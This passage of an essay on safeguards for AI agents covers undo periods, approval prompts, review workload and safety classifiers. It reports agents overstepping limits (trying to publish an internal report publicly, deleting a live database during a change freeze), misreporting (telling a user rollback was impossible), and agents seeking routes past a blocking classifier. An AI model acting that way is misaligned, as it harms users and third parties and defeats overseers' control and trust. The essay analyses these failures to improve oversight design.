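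**Disclosure is a harder problem, because no backup helps once an outsider has read something.** Anthropic reports that when one of its own agents failed to upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt. A sandbox, which confines an agent to an isolated computer, might not have. miclchen points out in *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?* that an agent in a sandbox can still send email if someone has connected it to an email account.

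The best safeguard is to stop the information before it leaves. Miclchen proposes software that sits between the agent and every outside service, turning emails into drafts and calendar invitations into tentative events until a person approves them. Auto mode checks whether code is going to a public or private destination, and its classifier is designed never to approve sending secrets outside. Delayed sending is weaker because it only helps if someone is watching. Gmail, for example, lets users cancel an email for up to 30 seconds.

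**Other people may also act on what an agent has done** before anyone corrects it. This happened in claims review, where private insurers paid catheter bills that Medicare had approved but was not paying. Drafts and tentative events reduce this risk, but the agent may mistake a draft for a sent message and follow up on something the recipient never received. The software can show the agent which actions are still pending, but the agent then has to plan around them, and urgent messages may arrive too late.

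**Agents also work faster than people can review their actions.** Miclchen estimates that a person could check 20 routine actions in two to five minutes, or 6 to 15 seconds each. If ten agents each produced 20 such actions an hour, reviewing them would take 20 to 50 minutes of every hour. At that pace, the reviewer might well approve actions by habit, as Anthropic's testers did.

An undo period lets people review the action afterwards instead, but it has to last long enough for someone to notice the mistake. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so 48 hours would have been more than enough. But a 48-hour period that starts on Friday afternoon ends on Sunday afternoon, which would have been too early for a company whose staff first looked on Monday.

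Finally, **the agent itself may judge what can be undone**. In July 2025 an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a user's live database during a freeze on changes, then told the user, Jason Lemkin, that a rollback was impossible. Vanlightly reports that Lemkin tried one anyway and got the data back. The PocketOS agent may have made the opposite error. It later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test system. A language model's account of why it acted may not be accurate, but the agent had not checked what the deletion would affect.

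A separate classifier reduces this risk, but Anthropic's missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands in the experiment. An agent that keeps trying other routes after being blocked may also find one that the classifier doesn't recognise. It is more reliable for the outside service to make the action reversible for everyone, as Railway did. The agent can then misjudge a deletion without destroying anything, as long as it can't also cancel the undo period.

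### Who gains from fewer prompts

Each approval prompt takes the user a few seconds, while the harm it might prevent is rare and may fall on someone else, so it is unsurprising that people switch the prompts off. Anthropic found that 62 percent of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. Nearly half of the active users of its command-line version had written their own rules for automatic approval, and most of those rules were broad enough to permit almost anything.

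Developers also have a reason to want fewer prompts, because an agent that keeps stopping is less useful. Anthropic says business customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25 percent more code changes. A company that decides which actions count as reversible can make its product faster by applying that label loosely, so few interruptions don't show that its classifier is careful.

Outside testing can partly correct for this. Anthropic paid Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, to attack auto mode, and the share of attacks that the classifier missed fell from 12 to 7 percent after improvements. The tests measured whether the classifier caught harmful actions that the testers had planted, but not how often an action it allowed as reversible turned out to be permanent. A company could show that by publishing how often users tried and failed to undo an agent's action.

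People who neither own nor sell the agent have the least influence. A doctor whose Medicare claim is refused gets a notice and can appeal through five levels. By contrast, the drivers who came to collect their cars from PocketOS's customers had no agreement with Cursor or Railway, and had probably never heard of either. If the recruiting agent in Miclchen's example wrongly marks an applicant as rejected, the employer can reverse that with a click, but the applicant doesn't know there is a mistake to contest.

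One engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses auto mode for all of his own coding but switches back to manual review when the agent comments on another team's work. A company could make this the default by requiring approval for any action that affects someone outside the user's team, even if the action is easy to undo. It could also put a responsible person's name on every message an agent sends, so that the recipient has someone to complain to.
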